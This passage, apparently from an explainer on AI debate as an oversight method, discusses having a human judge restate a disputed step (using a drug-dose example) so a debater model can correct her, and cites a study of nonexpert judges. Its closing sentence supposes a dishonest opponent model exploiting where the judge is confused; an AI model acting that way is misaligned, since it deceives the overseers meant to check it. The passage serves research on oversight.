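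A judge could also show what she has understood by restating the disputed step before giving her verdict. In the dose example, she might say that the kidney tests matter because the drug causes kidney damage. Her restatement would reveal that she had missed the real reason, and the first model could correct her, even if both models had treated that reason as obvious. None of the debate experiments described here included this step. In the study with human judges, some participants discussed the debate with one another afterward, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. However, they were talking with other nonexperts and had no debater to correct them. Restating the argument could also backfire, because a dishonest opponent would learn exactly where the judge was confused.
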